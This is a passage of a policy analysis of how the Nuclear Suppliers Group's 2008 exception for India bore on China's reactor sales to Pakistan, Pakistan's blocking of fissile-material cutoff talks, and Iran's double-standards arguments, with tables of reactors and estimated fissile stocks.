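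Accounts differ on whether China also promised to sell Pakistan no more than two power reactors. In June 2011, Hibbs (2011) reported in *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* that, according to people present when China joined the NSG, China told the group it had no intention of selling Pakistan any power reactors beyond Chashma-1 and -2. Joshi and Vishwanathan also describe such an undertaking, though Joshi relies on Hibbs. In his 2017 article, however, Hibbs writes only that China "did not disclose" any plans to export more. Rice's answer lists what China would supply but doesn't mention a pledge to supply nothing else, so it fits both versions.

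The record that could settle this is confidential. Whether China broke a promise or only left something out matters for judging its good faith. It matters less for judging the later sales because, on either account, when the members asked China what its old agreement covered, its answer did not include a third or fourth reactor at Chashma.

### The disclosure of Chashma-3 and Chashma-4

For several years the only evidence of further sales was rumour and the claims of Pakistani officials. In March 2010 Hibbs, of the Carnegie Endowment, visited a nuclear industry exhibition in Beijing. An engineering subsidiary of CNNC had put up a panel listing its construction projects through 2015, including two new reactors at Chashma. CNNC had also announced on its website that the two governments had signed a financing agreement in February. It removed the announcement after questions arose, according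 to The Washington Times (2010).

China had to decide how to present the sale to the NSG, whose members were due to meet in Christchurch, New Zealand, from 21 to 25 June. It could ask for an exception, claim that the old agreement covered the reactors, or ignore the guidelines, which were voluntary. Diplomats said in mid-June that it had not yet chosen (Hibbs 2010, *China, Pakistan, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group*). The United States wanted China to ask for an exception. Some other members preferred that China rely on the old agreement, though they doubted that this claim would be credible. A request for an exception would start a long argument about weakening the guidelines and expose individual governments to Chinese pressure, and if it failed, China might threaten to leave.

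China did not settle on a justification at Christchurch either. The sale was not on the formal agenda, but ten members asked about it. Chinese officials said in a short prepared statement that all their current and future nuclear trade would comply with China's commitments to the NPT and the NSG. They neither confirmed the sale nor explained why it would comply. This "left all its options open", according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Suppliers in New Zealand* (2010), though many of those present thought China was hinting at the grandfather clause.

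In its public statement, the group said only that it had taken note of "briefings on developments concerning non-NSG states", according to Arms Control Today's *NSG Makes Little Headway at Meeting*. Diplomats told The Hindu that this phrase referred to the Chinese plan.

A U.S. State Department spokesman said the new reactors appeared to go beyond the cooperation the group had accepted in 2004. If so, he said, China would need a specific exception by consensus, "as was done for India". In July Vann Van Diepen, the acting assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, told a House committee that the United States would vote against an exception. He added that it could not stop China from selling the reactors without asking for one, according to The Washington Times (2010).

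China chose that course. On 21 September 2010 it declared that an agreement with Pakistan from 2003 covered both reactors.

### The contract nobody saw

The 2003 date China gave for its agreement was convenient, because it fell just before China joined the group. But China had not mentioned these reactors when the members asked about its existing deals in 2004, and it never showed them a commercial contract from before it joined, which they had agreed in 2006 to require. The only deals on record for Chashma-3 and -4 date from 2010. The 2003 agreement may have mentioned further reactors in general terms, and on the loosest reading of the clause that might be enough.

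In 2011 China also told the NSG that in 2004 it had informed the IAEA of its intended reactor exports, as part of an expanded declaration under its Additional Protocol. Vishwanathan, drawing on Hibbs, points out that nobody could check this because such declarations are confidential. If the claim is true, China already had the plans in 2004 and did not share them with the NSG, which makes it look worse in one respect.

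At least one member, Germany, accepted China's case. Its government told parliament in June 2011 that the sale was an "old case" and that China could supply the reactors without violating the guidelines. Hibbs (2011), in *Condoleezza Rice and Germany on the Sino-Pakistan Deal*, found this hard to reconcile with what China had told the members, including Germany, in 2004. He also argued that a sound explanation would have convinced every member, but they had failed to agree on China's explanation at their meeting in the Netherlands that month: "It wasn't even close." They failed to agree again in Seattle in 2012.

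### The reactors China has supplied

China kept selling reactors to Pakistan. According to *NSG Plenary Meeting*, from the New Delhi defence institute IDSA, Indian analysts in 2013 discussed reports that the two countries had agreed on a further project, of 1,000 megawatts, under the same clause. Construction of two reactors at Karachi, much larger than the ones China had previously supplied to Pakistan, began in 2015 and 2016. They were the first exports of China's Hualong One design. In June 2023 Pakistan signed for a third Hualong One, Chashma-5.

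| Reactor | Gross size (megawatts) | Agreement | Status in November 2026 | Safeguards (all item-specific) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chashma-1 | 325 | 1991 contract | Operating | In place |
| Chashma-2 | About 325 | Before China joined the NSG in 2004 | Operating | In place |
| Chashma-3 | 340 | China cites 2003; financing agreed February 2010 | Operating | IAEA board approved in March 2011 |
| Chashma-4 | 340 | China cites 2003; financing agreed February 2010 | Operating | IAEA board approved in March 2011 |
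| Karachi-2 | About 1,100 | Reported in 2013 | Operating | In place |
| Karachi-3 | About 1,100 | Reported in 2013 | Operating | In place |
| Chashma-5 | 1,200 | June 2023 | Under construction, inner dome installed; power due September 2030 | IAEA board approved in March 2026 |

Pakistan's six operating reactors have a combined capacity of 3,530 megawatts, according to Dawn (2026). The two that China sold before joining the NSG account for about 650 of that. More than four-fifths of the capacity comes from sales that the United States thought needed an exception, or from later sales with an even weaker claim to the grandfather clause.

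The Washington Times gave a price of $2.4 billion for Chashma-3 and -4 together. Joshi cites a report of soft loans for up to 82 per cent of the cost, with a figure of about $1.9 billion. That figure is probably the loan, since 82 per cent of $2.4 billion is a little under $2 billion. For Chashma-5, World Nuclear News' *Dome installed at Pakistan's Chashma unit 5* (2026) gives $4.8 billion, which is the value of the deal at signing, and the final cost may differ. At about $4 million a megawatt, against $3.5 million for the earlier pair, the price is plausible for a larger and newer design.

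China's claim that its reactor sales were grandfathered under an agreement from before 2004 also became less believable with each sale. Joshi wrote in 2011 that China would find it extremely difficult to make that claim for any further reactors. Chashma-5 uses a design that China did not have in 2003, and Pakistan signed the deal for it in 2023.

### What the inspections settle

All of these reactors are under IAEA safeguards, or will be when they run. Inspectors can account for the fuel that goes into them and the plutonium in the fuel that comes out. This greatly reduces the most direct danger, which is that Pakistan would use a Chinese power reactor to make bomb material. The IAEA's board approved the safeguards agreement for Chashma-3 and -4 without objection in 2011, and the one for Chashma-5 unanimously on 4 March 2026.

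Some Indian analysts, though they have good reason to be suspicious, have played down the military value of the reactors. Joshi reports their view that Pakistan's arsenal depends on its enrichment plant at Kahuta, its heavy-water reactor at Khushab and its stock of uranium, none of which the Chashma sales change. The article from the Delhi institute, by contrast, says that many people regard the civilian trade as a cover for supplying Khushab. It gives no evidence for that claim, and safeguards on Chashma could not disprove it, because they cover only the material at Chashma, not other shipments.

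Critics worried that imported fuel would free India's domestic uranium for bombs, but this concern applies less to Pakistan. India already had power reactors running on domestic uranium, which imports could replace. Pakistan's Chinese reactors are additional plants that came with Chinese fuel, so importing it frees little domestic uranium. Cheap loans might still free some government money, and training civilian nuclear engineers could help a weapons programme that needs similar skills, but these effects are indirect.

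The inspections, however, do not resolve the NSG's objection. The 1992 rule was meant to make outsiders choose between nuclear trade and an uninspected programme. Pakistan has received seven reactors without having to choose, and its plants at Kahuta and Khushab remain closed to inspectors. The IAEA's board approved the inspections, but its role is to decide how to inspect a plant. Once China had decided to build the reactors, refusing a safeguards agreement would only have left them uninspected.

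### Why nobody enforced the rule

The NSG acts by consensus, so it could not have declared the sale a violation, let alone punished it, unless China agreed. Any member can block an exception, but the group cannot stop a member that goes ahead without asking for one. China had little reason to request an exception, which the United States had promised to block, when it could instead claim that the sale did not need one.

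Individual governments could have put pressure on China, which imported uranium from Australia, Canada and Kazakhstan and whose nuclear industry depended on companies in France, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Hibbs pointed out this leverage before the Christchurch meeting. But using it would have hurt the governments' own interests, and most had other priorities.

The United States wanted Chinese votes for sanctions on Iran, Chinese help with North Korea and a stronger Chinese currency. It also needed Pakistan's cooperation against the Taliban and al-Qaeda, and it was talking to Pakistan about its energy shortage. In March 2011 Robert Blake, an assistant secretary of state, said that Chashma-3 and -4 would be "inconsistent" with China's commitments, but in the same remarks he stressed the need to support Pakistan's energy development. Joshi thinks Washington acquiesced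 more because of the war against the Taliban than because of Pakistan's need for electricity.

Expelling China was a worse option. In 2010 China had 60 per cent of the reactors under construction worldwide, and it was preparing to export. Outside the group, it could have ignored the other suppliers, including on enrichment and reprocessing technology, the exports that worry them most.

Some officials also thought the trade was too small to fight over. In May 2011, officials from 30 NSG governments attended a Carnegie Endowment workshop in Brussels. *The Future of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs 2011) reports that some participants said negotiating criteria for an exception for Pakistan would take more effort than it was worth to stop a small amount of trade. The trade has since grown by three reactors, each more than three times the size of those they were discussing.

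India could have led the opposition, but it asked China only for "clarity and transparency" and did not publicly oppose the sale. It had just received an exception itself, and by late 2010 it had American support for joining the group.

### What the sales did to the NSG's authority

Participants in the Brussels workshop warned that the group would lose credibility if China did not reach some agreement with it. China never did. By 2017 the group had stopped actively pursuing the matter, although most member governments had privately concluded that Russia's sales to India and China's to Pakistan departed from the guidelines. In 2016 the Arms Control Association accused China of also breaking the consensus of the 2010 NPT review conference, according to Rediff's *China violates NSG rules with N-supply to Pakistan* (2016). That conference had reaffirmed the full-scope condition weeks before the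 Christchurch meeting.

The damage seems to be mostly limited to that condition. Officials from NSG governments told Hibbs in 2017 that they were broadly confident no supplier would knowingly approve exports to a proliferator, and most did not see Russia's or China's export plans as a proliferation risk. Other guidelines still had force. France refused to sell India enrichment equipment, citing the 2011 guideline that reserves such goods for NPT members. France had promoted the exception for India, so its refusal shows that a supplier can favour a customer and still respect the group's stricter limits.

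Because China claimed the reactor sales were grandfathered instead of requesting an exception, the other members also lost a chance to bargain. They could have asked China and Pakistan for something in return for an exception, such as better security for nuclear materials or a commitment not to test nuclear weapons. Hibbs and his colleagues at Carnegie proposed terms of this kind in 2010 and 2011.

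### How much the exception explains

Hibbs (2010), in *The Breach*, argued that the India deal set a precedent that had "opened the door for China". Pakistan had been asking for two more reactors since 2004, he wrote, but China did not agree until American, French, Japanese and Russian firms were about to sell to India. A Congressional Research Service (2006) report had already warned that China might use the deal to justify such a sale.

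The best evidence is what officials said in 2006. Rice said she knew of no Chinese plans. A Chinese foreign ministry official told an American diplomat that reports of a two-reactor sale were baseless, according to an American cable that WikiLeaks later released. Pakistani officials said that China intended to sell more reactors but would not announce this until India and the United States had approved their agreement. Pakistani officials had an interest in exaggerating China's support, but later events fit their account. The American agreement with India came into force in late 2008, and the two reactors appeared on the CNNC panel in early 2010. Joshi also writes that Pakistan wanted to conclude the deal in 2006, while China preferred to see whether India got its exception.

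If China had been confident that its 2003 agreement covered the reactors, it could have sold them in 2006. Its decision to wait suggests that it expected objections and hoped the exception would weaken them. Hibbs suggests that this hope may even be why China let the India exception pass, when it could have blocked it and had good strategic reasons to do so. Chinese officials have also cited the India deal to justify the sale, Joshi writes, though China's formal argument to the NSG was always based on the 2003 agreement.

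The same Pakistani statements are also the best evidence against the critics, because they show that China meant to sell the reactors before the NSG had decided anything about India. Joshi says that preparations were already under way when the American plan for India became public in July 2005. He concludes that it "may not be completely accurate" to call the sale a direct result of the India deal.

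China also had enough reasons of its own to sell Pakistan reactors. It wanted a strong Pakistan as a counterweight to India, access to ports on the Arabian Sea and a record of successful exports for its nuclear industry. Russia was already building reactors in India, citing an old agreement, without having shown a contract and despite American objections. China therefore did not need the India exception to see that Russia's approach could work.

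Still, Russia's experience was not entirely encouraging. The other members had failed to stop it from supplying reactors, but it suspended its fuel supplies to Tarapur in 2004 after they objected. Without the exception, the United States could have demanded that China respect the rule without having just set it aside itself. China might have sold the reactors anyway, since the guidelines were voluntary in both 2006 and 2010. But it had held back while India's exemption was undecided, and a firm refusal might have made it hold back longer or ask for the group's consent.

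The exception had no influence on the sale of Chashma-1 and -2, which came earlier. It probably affected the timing of the Chashma-3 and -4 sale and softened the response, which makes it a partial precedent, but China already intended to sell them. The Karachi reactors and Chashma-5 are harder to link to the exception. By the time China sold them, it needed a first foreign customer for a new design, and it had learned from its own sale in 2010 that the other suppliers would complain for a year or two and then move on.

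## Did the exception make Pakistan block a ban on bomb material?

Pakistan has blocked the start of negotiations on a fissile material cutoff treaty since early 2010, and the India exception explains less of this than Pakistani diplomats have often claimed. When the NSG voted, Pakistan was already expanding its plutonium production and already objected to the proposed treaty, and eight months after the vote it agreed to a plan for talks. But in 2011 its ambassador said Pakistan would enter the talks if it received the same exception, so for a time it was also using its veto to bargain.

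### The treaty and the Conference on Disarmament

Producing plutonium or highly enriched uranium is the hardest step in building a bomb (Nuclear Monitor, 2008), so a treaty banning their production for weapons would limit how many bombs a country could ever make.

The five nuclear-weapon states would lose little by accepting the ban, because they have stopped production and already have large stocks. Russia has about 88 tonnes of plutonium available for weapons and the United States about 38, while India and Pakistan have less than a tonne each, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of arms-control experts. India and Pakistan are still producing bomb material, so the ban would affect them far more.

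Governments disagree mainly about existing stocks. If the treaty covered only future production, a country with less material than its rival could never catch up. The 1995 mandate for the talks, named after the Canadian diplomat Gerald Shannon, left open whether the treaty would cover existing stocks.

The talks were to take place in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, whose 65 member states include India and Pakistan. The Conference makes decisions by consensus and needs a programme of work before it can negotiate. A programme normally lasts one annual session, so the members have to agree again the next year. One government can therefore stop a negotiation by refusing to approve the programme. In 2022 and 2024 the members acknowledged a "longstanding impasse" over starting negotiations on any subject, in decisions reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT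 Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

### Pakistan agreed in 2009 and refused in 2010

On 29 May 2009 the conference adopted a programme that focused mainly on cutoff negotiations under the Shannon mandate. Pakistan did not block the programme, though it could have. The session ended before negotiations began, and from early 2010 Pakistan refused to let them start. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Pakistan was then the only country publicly opposing the talks.

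This order of events counts against the claim that the exception caused the refusal, because Pakistan already knew India's terms when it accepted the programme. In *Pakistan's Conditions for an FMCT*, a letter published in Arms Control Today, the Pakistani physicist and IPFM member A. H. Nayyar wrote that Pakistan had added the exception to its list of objections in 2008. If so, Pakistan already had this objection when it let the programme pass in May 2009.

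Pakistan may have seen little risk in agreeing to the programme, since doing so did not commit it to any treaty text. It may also have become more worried as India signed nuclear agreements with one supplier after another. Pakistan refused at about the time it was asking Washington for a nuclear agreement like India's, which fits the idea that it wanted something to trade, though the timing alone does not prove that.

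### What Ambassador Akram said in 2011

Zamir Akram, the country's ambassador to the conference, explained Pakistan's position in October 2011 in an interview published as Arms Control Today's *The South Asian Nuclear Balance*. The interviewers noted that independent estimates put India's and Pakistan's stocks of weapons-usable material at roughly similar levels. Akram answered that, whatever the count, the India exception had been the "game changer".

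Like Kimball in 2008, he believed that imported fuel would free India's own material for weapons. He also thought the inspections India had accepted were too weak to guarantee that no imported material would go to weapons.

The interviewers accepted for the sake of argument that India was ahead and could expand faster. They asked why Pakistan did not want to stop production immediately, since a ban would keep the gap from growing. Akram replied that Pakistan first needed enough material for a credible "second-strike" capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. He could not say how much that was, because it depended on what India would build.

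His answer makes sense if Pakistan cared more about reaching a certain level than about the size of the gap. But a government with such a target has a reason to oppose any ban until it gets there. The exception may have raised Pakistan's target, but Pakistan would have had one without it.

When the interviewers asked why Pakistan was stopping other countries from negotiating, Akram began to deny it and then conceded, "okay, we're blocking in the CD" (the Conference on Disarmament). He said the others could negotiate somewhere else, and that the five nuclear-weapon states could turn their halt in production into a treaty among themselves, which India could join.

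He also called the Shannon mandate "an eyewash". He said its ambiguity about stocks could have worked in the late 1990s, but that after the exception Pakistan needed a clear commitment to negotiate reductions. But later in the interview he said Pakistan would enter the talks if it had an exception like India's, even if the mandate remained ambiguous.

The interviewers pointed out that this would not solve the problem he had described. Pakistan's civilian nuclear programme was much smaller than India's, and they did not think it was as short of uranium. Imported fuel would therefore help Pakistan's weapons production much less than he expected it to help India's, and the gap in material would remain.

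Akram did not dispute this, but replied that "it would place us on a par." He had already said that the principle mattered more than the practical benefits, because Pakistan had as much right as India to a nuclear capability. He also said Pakistan was "willing to pay the price" of starting negotiations in return for equal treatment.

Pakistan was therefore asking for equal status to remedy a military danger that equal status would not reduce. Akram may have considered the danger less urgent than he had claimed, or he may have thought that entering the talks would do Pakistan little harm. The conference's consensus rule also applies to the text of a treaty, so Pakistan could have joined the negotiations and still blocked the result.

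Nayyar suspected something similar. He thought Pakistan might slow the talks while it built up its stocks, and might not sign a treaty even if the others agreed on one. He also warned that Akram's offer could isolate Pakistan. Several countries had quietly supported Pakistan because they too wanted the treaty to reduce stocks, or wanted the conference to take up other subjects. They might lose sympathy if Pakistan was ready to drop these demands in exchange for nuclear trade.

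### Other reasons to keep producing

The strongest alternative explanation is that Pakistan was expanding Khushab, the site in Punjab where it makes plutonium for weapons. The first reactor there has been running since the late 1990s. By 2009 Pakistan was building two more, and analysts expected the second reactor alone to more than double the country's plutonium production. Work on both began before the NSG voted, although some of it may have followed the American announcement of July 2005. A ban agreed in 2010 would have stopped the new reactors from making plutonium for weapons just as they were being finished.

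Pakistan now has four reactors at Khushab. Only the fourth may have been a response to the exception itself, but it would also have been a natural next step in a programme that was already growing.

Pakistan's generals also worried about India's conventional army. Akram brought up "Cold Start", an Indian plan for quick, limited strikes into Pakistani territory. He said Pakistan could not afford to match India "tank for tank" and had found a more cost-effective response in small nuclear weapons for the battlefield. These weapons increase the demand for plutonium, which is well suited to compact warheads. The number of these weapons Pakistan wants depends largely on the Indian forces it expects to face, so it would have had this reason to produce more plutonium even if India had made no more bombs.

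Akram described the nuclear agreement as part of a wider American partnership with India that included missile defence technology and modern fighter aircraft. India was also buying arms from Russia and Israel, and had arranged to lease nuclear-powered submarines from Russia. None of these deals needed the NSG's permission. If they also worried Pakistan, refusing the exception would have removed only part of the worry.

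Pakistan's objection about stocks is older still. Nayyar writes that Pakistan had resisted talks for years, arguing that the mandate did not explicitly deal with India's larger stockpile. Other governments have shared some of this doubt. In 2014 South Africa supported negotiations but was sceptical of a treaty that would restrict only future production, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Japan assumes the CD presidency*. Pakistan therefore had a respectable argument for refusing before 2008 and did not need the exception to justify it.

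However, these explanations account for the change between May 2009 and early 2010 no better than the exception does. When Pakistan let the programme through in May 2009, it was already building at Khushab, worrying about India's army and complaining about stocks.

### Did the gap in material grow?

Akram predicted that India would use the exception to pull further ahead. The table compares independent estimates of the two countries' stocks. The Indian figure for the years before 2008 comes from Mian and colleagues (2006), and the Pakistani figures for those years come from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *What Are the Requirements for Pakistan to Field an Effective Minimum Deterrent*, written when Khushab had one reactor. The 2010 figures are IPFM's, as reproduced in *Global stocks of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, 2010* (2013). The 2025 figures are from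 Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, except for India's enriched uranium, which is from IPFM's *Countries*.

| Stock, in tonnes | Before 2008 | 2010 | Start of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India: plutonium for weapons | About 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Pakistan: plutonium for weapons | 0.04–0.08 | 0.1 | 0.62 |
| Pakistan: highly enriched uranium for weapons | 1.1–1.35 | 2.6 | About 5.5 |
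| India: highly enriched uranium, mainly for submarine fuel | – | 1.3 | 5.7 (start of 2024) |
| India: plutonium from power reactors | – | 3.7 | About 11 |

The balance of material set aside for weapons shifted in Pakistan's favour. India's lead in weapons plutonium fell from about 0.4 tonnes in 2010 to about 0.1 tonnes, and Pakistan's stock of highly enriched uranium for weapons doubled.

The change is clearer when the stockpiles are roughly converted into bombs. Mian and colleagues estimated that 500 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium would make about a hundred bombs, or 5 kilograms each. A common figure for uranium is 25 kilograms a bomb. At these rates, Pakistan had enough material for 50 to 70 bombs before 2008, and India had enough for about 100. By 2010 Pakistan had enough for about 125, while India still had enough for about 100. By 2025 Pakistan had enough for about 345 and India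 for about 145. These estimates are uncertain, but Pakistan is ahead even at the bottom of its 2025 range and the top of India's.

India, however, has built more of its material into weapons. In 2010 Pakistan may have had more warheads than India, but by 2026 SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, counted 190 for India and 170 for Pakistan, according to Scroll.in's *India focusing on long-range nuclear weapons capable of hitting China* (2026). India's total implies that its bombs need less than 5 kilograms of plutonium each. Pakistan has more material left over, so it could erase India's lead by building more warheads.

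India's plutonium from power reactors could prove Pakistan right. The stock appears to have about tripled since 2010, although the latest estimate could be wrong by 6 tonnes either way. The 2008 bargain left almost all of it outside international inspection. Kristensen and Korda do not count it as directly available for weapons because India intends it as fuel for breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they use. But they note that such plutonium can in principle be used in bombs. Even at 10 kilograms each, 11 tonnes would be enough for more than a thousand bombs.

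Much of the disagreement about India's potential comes from how people count this plutonium. In 2014 the Pakistani analyst Mansoor Ahmed estimated that at the end of 2013 India had 800 to 1,000 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium, 2 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 15 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium. A claim in Dawn that India could make 2,000 weapons came from this estimate, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2016). At the rates used above, well over 1,500 of those weapons would have to be made from the reactor-grade plutonium. Ahmed's figures for both kinds of plutonium were also higher than IPFM's estimates of India's stocks ten years later.

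Pakistani officials have claimed more than the evidence supports. According to Dawn, Aizaz Chaudhry, then foreign secretary, said the exception had let India "exponentially" increase its stocks of fissile material. India's weapon-grade plutonium grew by less than half in about fifteen years, while Pakistan's weapons plutonium grew about sixfold. In 2010 India shut CIRUS, one of its two reactors making plutonium for weapons, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials lists only the other, Dhruva, as still operating.

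Akram was speaking of what India might do, so he could reply that India has the potential to expand production even if it has not yet used it. Daryl Kimball made a similar point in 2010, when he wrote that Pakistan's concerns would probably last as long as India's production potential was greater than its own. If Pakistan's fear rests on that potential, no later figures could show that it was exaggerated, and no limit on India's actual stocks would remove it unless the limit also covered the power-reactor plutonium.

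### The deadlock in 2026

The conference has still not begun to negotiate the treaty. In the autumn of 2025 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on its annual resolution about the conference. Pakistan voted against a paragraph that asked the conference's members to bear the 2009 programme in mind, which it had previously accepted for the sake of unity. It said that a ban on future production alone would "perpetuate asymmetries" and that the Shannon mandate had "outlived its utility".

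Pakistan did not mention India or the NSG in this explanation, which would be surprising if the exception were still its main reason. A government will not give every argument it has in a short statement about one paragraph. But in 2011 Akram had said the exception was why the mandate could no longer work, and by 2025 Pakistan was rejecting the mandate because of stocks, its older objection. Pakistan also no longer had any obvious prospect of the trade that Akram had suggested.

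In August 2026 Pakistan took over the presidency of the conference for the last part of the year's session. Its representative, Tahir Hussain Andrabi, said the conference's rules were not to blame for the impasse, since the conference had negotiated important treaties under essentially the same rules. APP's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026) reports that he compared the conference to a bus whose passengers cannot agree on a destination. The cutoff treaty was still among the long-standing issues for discussion.

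Pakistan is not the only obstacle. Akram had told the UN that the conference's members also lacked consensus on negotiating nuclear disarmament or guarantees for states without nuclear weapons. He was defending his own government, but the conference has not negotiated on those two subjects. In the 2026 debates the United States complained that China was the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states without a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons, according to the Pakistani research centre CISS (2026). The five never took up Akram's suggestion of a treaty among themselves, which Pakistan could not have vetoed.

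### A small cause and a useful argument

The exception probably mattered less to Pakistan's refusal than the Indian army and the unfinished reactors at Khushab. Without it, Pakistan would still have had unfinished reactors in 2010 and less material than its generals wanted, which were reasons enough to delay a ban. The exception may have made the refusal firmer, because it strengthened the officials who argued that India's potential was growing. But Pakistan accepted the 2009 programme, which suggests that the exception was not decisive in the first months.

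Pakistan did use its veto as a bargaining chip in 2011. Akram said Pakistan would accept an ambiguous mandate for talks if it got the same exception as India. Like Pakistan's requests to Washington, this demand followed from the precedent set for India. Nobody tested the offer, because no supplier was prepared to give Pakistan the exception. Even if one had agreed, Pakistan was offering only to start talks, and it had told the same interviewers that it needed to keep producing bomb material.

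The exception mostly gave Pakistan a justification for blocking the ban. Pakistan could present a decision about its own arsenal as a response to unfair treatment, and the treatment was unfair enough that the argument was hard to dismiss. Blocking the talks also weakened the bargain the NSG had made with India. The suppliers granted the exception partly in return for India's promise to work towards a cutoff treaty, and while Pakistan blocks the talks, India can keep that promise without stopping production.

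## How did Iran use the exception, and did the argument help it?

Iran cited the American deal with India, and later the Nuclear Suppliers Group's decision, as evidence that the nuclear rules punished members of the treaty and rewarded a country that had stayed outside it and built weapons. Pakistan wanted the same terms as India, but Iran wanted other governments to see its treatment as unfair. Iranian officials made this argument from 2006 to 2010, then mostly used other examples. It did not stop the UN Security Council from imposing four rounds of sanctions, and China and Russia voted for every one.

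### What Iranian officials said about India

Ali Larijani, Iran's chief nuclear negotiator, compared Iran's treatment with India's on CNN on 12 January 2006. According to Indian foreign ministry notes quoted in Dawn, he complained that Americans suspected Iran of wanting weapons in the future, while India already had them and had extensive nuclear relations. He called this a "dual standard".

On 31 July 2006 the Security Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium. Javad Zarif, Iran's ambassador to the UN, replied that the treaty would last only if members got the benefits of membership and "non-members are not rewarded for their intransigence". The American analyst Paul Kerr recorded the remark as proof that Iran raised the India deal in the dispute over its own programme (Kerr (2006), in *Iran and India*).

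Larijani gave a fuller version five days later to Ram, Varadarajan and Cherian (2006), in *Iran wants nuclear talks, but not at gunpoint*. He said the Americans were concluding a long-term nuclear energy agreement with India, which rejected the treaty and had the bomb, while Iran, a treaty member without a bomb, faced threats. He added that India was a friendly country and that his quarrel was only with Washington. Iran had commercial reasons to be tactful, since it had a $5 billion contract to sell India liquefied natural gas.

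After the NSG's vote, Iran took the complaint to the treaty's meetings. Its working paper for the talks that prepared the 2010 review conference, *The issue of non-compliance with articles I, III, IV and VI* (2009), said the decision had "severely damaged" the treaty and was "another manifestation of double standards". Iran's deputy foreign minister, Mohammad Ali Hosseini, repeated the charge in New York that May without naming India. Cuba, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, also criticised the decision, according to a Reuters report in TradeArabia, *Iran assails West, Israel at nuclear talks* (2009).

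The campaign peaked at the May 2010 review conference. Ali Asghar Soltanieh, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, told a committee that the NSG had decided to supply "a non-party with an active nuclear-weapons programme" and that Western countries were rewarding states outside the treaty (United Nations, *Summary record of the 1st meeting*, 2010). President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad had addressed the conference a week earlier. His passage on double standards concerned only Israel, but he also proposed ending all nuclear cooperation with countries outside the treaty and punishing governments that continued it (Ahmadinejad 2010).

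Iran was therefore asking the suppliers to take back what they had given India. *The issue of non-compliance with articles I, III, IV and VI* (Islamic Republic of Iran, 2010), an updated version of the 2009 paper, suggested as a model the Chemical Weapons Convention, which restricts trade in dangerous chemicals with countries that have not joined. The proposal was consistent with the promise NPT members made in 1995, but it had little chance because the governments that had just approved the exception were among those that would have had to adopt it.

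### What India received and what Iran was offered

Iran's officials made the least use of the strongest part of their comparison with India. In June 2006, the five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany had offered Iran light-water reactors and nuclear fuel if it voluntarily suspended enrichment. India was about to gain access to similar goods without having to stop making bomb material.

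The sanctions were also narrower than Iran's account suggests. When the Council restricted nuclear trade with Iran in December 2006, it exempted equipment and fuel for light-water reactors, so Russia could finish the power reactor it was building at Bushehr and supply the fuel. The main dispute was over Iran's right to enrich uranium. The India exception did little to help Iran's argument on that point, because the NSG had kept its members' duty to show restraint in selling enrichment technology to India.

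### The legal reply

India's Ministry of External Affairs answered Larijani within days of his CNN interview. Its *Statement by Ministry of External Relations Spokesperson* (2006) said that each state has a sovereign right to decide which treaties to enter and must then comply fully with its obligations. India had not ratified the NPT or concluded a full-scope safeguards agreement, but Iran had done so in 1970 and 1974 respectively, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2015) sets out.

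In September 2005 the IAEA's board found that Iran had not complied with its safeguards agreement. Iran had hidden enrichment work from inspectors for nearly two decades, and some of the equipment came from Abdul Qadeer Khan's network. The IAEA and American intelligence agencies separately concluded that Iran had run a weapons programme until 2003, according to a Reuters report in RTHK's *US, Iran clash at UN over Tehran's nuclear programme* (2026). India did not break any comparable promise by keeping its military reactors undeclared.

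Iran could fairly answer that the NPT does not prohibit enrichment. But hiding it broke Iran's safeguards agreement, and from 2006 the Security Council's orders to suspend it were binding on Iran as a UN member. Soltanieh objected that the IAEA should be the only judge of members' nuclear activities, but the agency's statute requires its board to report non-compliance to the Council. So the legal reply to Iran's argument is convincing as far as Iran's own conduct is concerned.

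India's freedom to stay out of the treaty does not answer Iran's other legal charge. Iran said that the suppliers, as treaty members, broke Article III.2, the clause on safeguards for exports, by trading with India. Their defence is the Zangger committee's narrower reading of that clause. Iran called the violation "clear", but that ignored more than thirty years of contrary practice.

Iran had a better case on the political promises of 1995. It accused the nuclear-weapon states of abandoning their commitment to bring every country into the treaty. But neither working paper quoted paragraph 12, the more specific promise that new supply would require full-scope safeguards. Iran may not have wanted to endorse this restriction because it objected to suppliers' restrictions in general.

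### Do the rules reward staying out?

The reply that India broke no obligation supports this part of Iran's complaint rather than answering it. If obligations bind only the countries that accept them, a government that wants both bombs and nuclear trade does best to accept none and wait. India now has both, which the treaty does not allow for its non-nuclear-weapon members.

Iran was a poor example of the injustice, however. The Council sanctioned it for concealment and defiance, while other treaty members, such as Japan, enrich uranium under inspection without penalty. A country like Japan has a stronger complaint than Iran, because it gave up the option of nuclear weapons, kept its promise, and saw India obtain much the same trade without giving up anything similar.

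The reward was also hard to get. India waited thirty-four years, and the NSG exempted it by name, so leaving the treaty would not have brought another country the same terms. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and the Security Council imposed sanctions after it tested a bomb in 2006. North Korea was the more relevant precedent for a member tempted to leave. India's case mattered more to members deciding whether to accept further restrictions, since it showed that the suppliers might later waive those restrictions for another country.

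### India's votes against Iran

The nuclear deal hurt Iran's position in the dispute over its nuclear programme before the NSG had voted. On 24 September 2005, two months after the American announcement, India voted for the IAEA board's finding of non-compliance. The finding passed by 22 votes to 1, with Venezuela against and 12 countries abstaining, including China, Russia, Brazil, Pakistan and South Africa. On 4 February 2006 India again voted with the majority when the board decided, by 27 votes to 3 with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council.

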